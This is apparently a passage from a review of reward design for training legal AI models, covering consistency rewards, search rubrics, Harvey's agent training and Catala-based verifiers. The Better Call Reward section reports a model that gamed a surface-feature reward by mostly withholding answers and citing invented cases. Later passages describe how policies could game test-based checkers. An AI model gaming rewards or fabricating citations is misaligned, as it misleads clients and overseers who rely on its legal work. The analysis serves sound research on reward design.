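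Another comparison has a similar problem. The researchers retrained a 7B model to organise its reasoning in other ways, and the four-step version had a sentence score of 0.551, against 0.525 for an issue tree and 0.503 for free-form reasoning. But they also changed the reward to suit each format, and only the four-step version had a separate sentencing step whose consistency they could reward.

The cases also contain little structure to learn, since they average 1.04 articles and 1.02 charges each, and an article usually corresponds to a single charge. Without retraining, the 7B model's sentence score fell to 0.452 on cases with several charges and 0.351 on cases with several defendants. It still beat the version trained only to imitate the explanations, which scored 0.348 and 0.246.

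Kang and colleagues also report that their measure of consistency across the whole chain rose during training. The measure uses the same three scores as the reward, so it cannot show whether the reasoning improved. Their blind test is better evidence. In it, three legal experts each assessed 800 cases and accepted the trained model's sentencing step 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the version trained only by imitation.

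The researchers tested the model on 500 cases, changing one decisive fact in each, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, much as HYPO did with its hypotheticals. The trained model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for the imitation-only version. Designers can use such tests for any legal model, because they check whether the answer depends on the right facts without needing the judge to assess the reasoning. To learn what the consistency term contributed, the researchers would also have to test a model trained without it.

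### Rewarding searches and long assignments

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to the searches a model makes before predicting a judgment. In the case of the borrowed phone, "elements of the crime of fraud" is a poor query. It is better to search for whether the victim meant to hand over the property, which separates fraud from theft. A language model derives the criteria by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same case, and updates them as the model being trained improves.

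In the comparisons, the right article and charge are a prerequisite. An attempt that has both but the wrong sentence ranks above any attempt with a wrong article or charge, even one with the right sentence. The reward for the searches is nevertheless a weighted average, which the method adds to the rewards for outcome and format. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 61.5 across two Chinese benchmarks, compared with 59.9 when Yang and colleagues used only an ordinary outcome-based reward. When they kept the first set of criteria throughout, the gains diminished in later rounds.

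Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes training on longer assignments, such as reviewing the documents for an acquisition and writing a memo. Harvey reports that, on its own benchmark, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 passed 91.3% of criteria after training, up from 85.3%. It passed every criterion on only 12.6% of assignments, up from 5.9%, so a client who needs every point covered would still find a gap in most of them.

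Many of the gains came from basic working habits. By Harvey's count, 185 criteria changed from fail to pass because the model now always produced the required document, 243 because it used exact figures, and 70 because it kept to the source documents. Harvey's account compares the model before and after training, so it does not show whether a structured reward would have worked better than a flat one.

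### A model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk deliberately rewarded the appearance of legal work. They trained Qwen3-8B on a score that combined the number of citations, the density of legal jargon and the length of the response. They then asked it 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The first two rows below show counts calculated from their percentages.

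| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 288 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 160 | 23 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |

The model mostly stopped giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic, and they prove that withholding an answer is the best response to any reward for surface features that does not penalise withholding. They also take the higher accuracy in the last row as a sign that the model had kept its ability. With only 35 answers, that increase could easily be due to chance, or the model may have answered only the easier questions. After training, 89.3% of its citations were implausible, and many were slightly altered names of real landmark cases.

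Points for a correct answer would help only if points for other features could not outweigh them. If a correct answer earned 5 points and each citation earned 1, a wrong answer with six invented citations would outscore a correct answer with none. A designer could cap the credit for citations and give it only when the response contains an answer. A program would also have to check that each cited case exists, because otherwise the model would learn to give a definite answer and surround it with invented cases.

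### Verified statutes as a reward

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose replacing the language model judge with a program that checks formal legal code. They take the idea from mathematics, where a language model proposes a proof and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Here, the model being trained translates a statute into an extension of Catala that can also express obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and calculate with dates.

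In Catala, if exactly one exception applies, its result replaces that of the general rule. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor an exception applies, it reports a gap. The checker would look for conflicts, gaps, and operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a date to a sum of money. It would also search for inputs that break a stated constraint, for example by making a tax negative.

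The basic reward has three levels:

| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| The code is well formed and passes its tests | Full |
| The code is well formed but fails a test | Partial |
| The code is not well formed | None |

The tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples. This reward trains a model to encode law, not to write a memo.

The checker can miss errors in calculating deadlines under German law. Suppose a one-month period starts with a letter that arrives on 31 January 2026. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the month's last day, the 28th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. Heydari and Leowald propose having the checker prove that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it. But a program that omits the weekend rule gives 28 February, which also satisfies this constraint. Only a worked example in which the period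 ends on a weekend would expose the error.

The authors acknowledge this gap between a law and its formal version, but claim that the policy cannot game the reward in the relevant sense. This holds only for the properties the checker proves. A policy could still pass a finite set of tests by treating those examples as special cases. Code can also apply the wrong rule without error, as it did in Robodebt. The full proposal also translates the code back into ordinary language to check it against the statute, though a language model would presumably have to do at least part of that work.

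The proposal offers a weaker guarantee for vaguer law. When courts decide whether an activity affects trade between American states enough for Congress to regulate it, they consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The program would require the policy to mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral, in the right order and with a reason. It could confirm that all five entries exist, but not that any of them is right. Like the nationality program, it would not do the ascription itself, but it would get the answers from a language model instead of the user. A policy trained with this reward to write memos could therefore earn it by giving five empty reasons.

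Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually settles vague terms. But in one of their own examples, a court held that a floating construction platform was not a "vessel", and an appeals court later treated that decision as settling the status of a dredge. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the dredge was a vessel. Code based on the earlier cases would have rewarded the wrong answer without signalling any uncertainty.

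The paper reports no test of the system against other legal AI. The closest evidence it cites is an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. Of the code it produced, 88.8% was syntactically valid, but valid code can still state the wrong rule. The proposal also needs a collection of statutes that experts have encoded correctly, but the Australian copyright experiment showed how much legally trained coders can differ over the same provisions.

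A narrower use would avoid much of this. Lawyers and programmers could encode the German deadline rules once, test them thoroughly, and use the program to check a single criterion in an ordinary rubric. A memo that gives 2 March would pass and one that gives 28 February would fail, with no language model deciding the correct date. Someone would still have to confirm from the client's papers that the letter arrived on 31 January.
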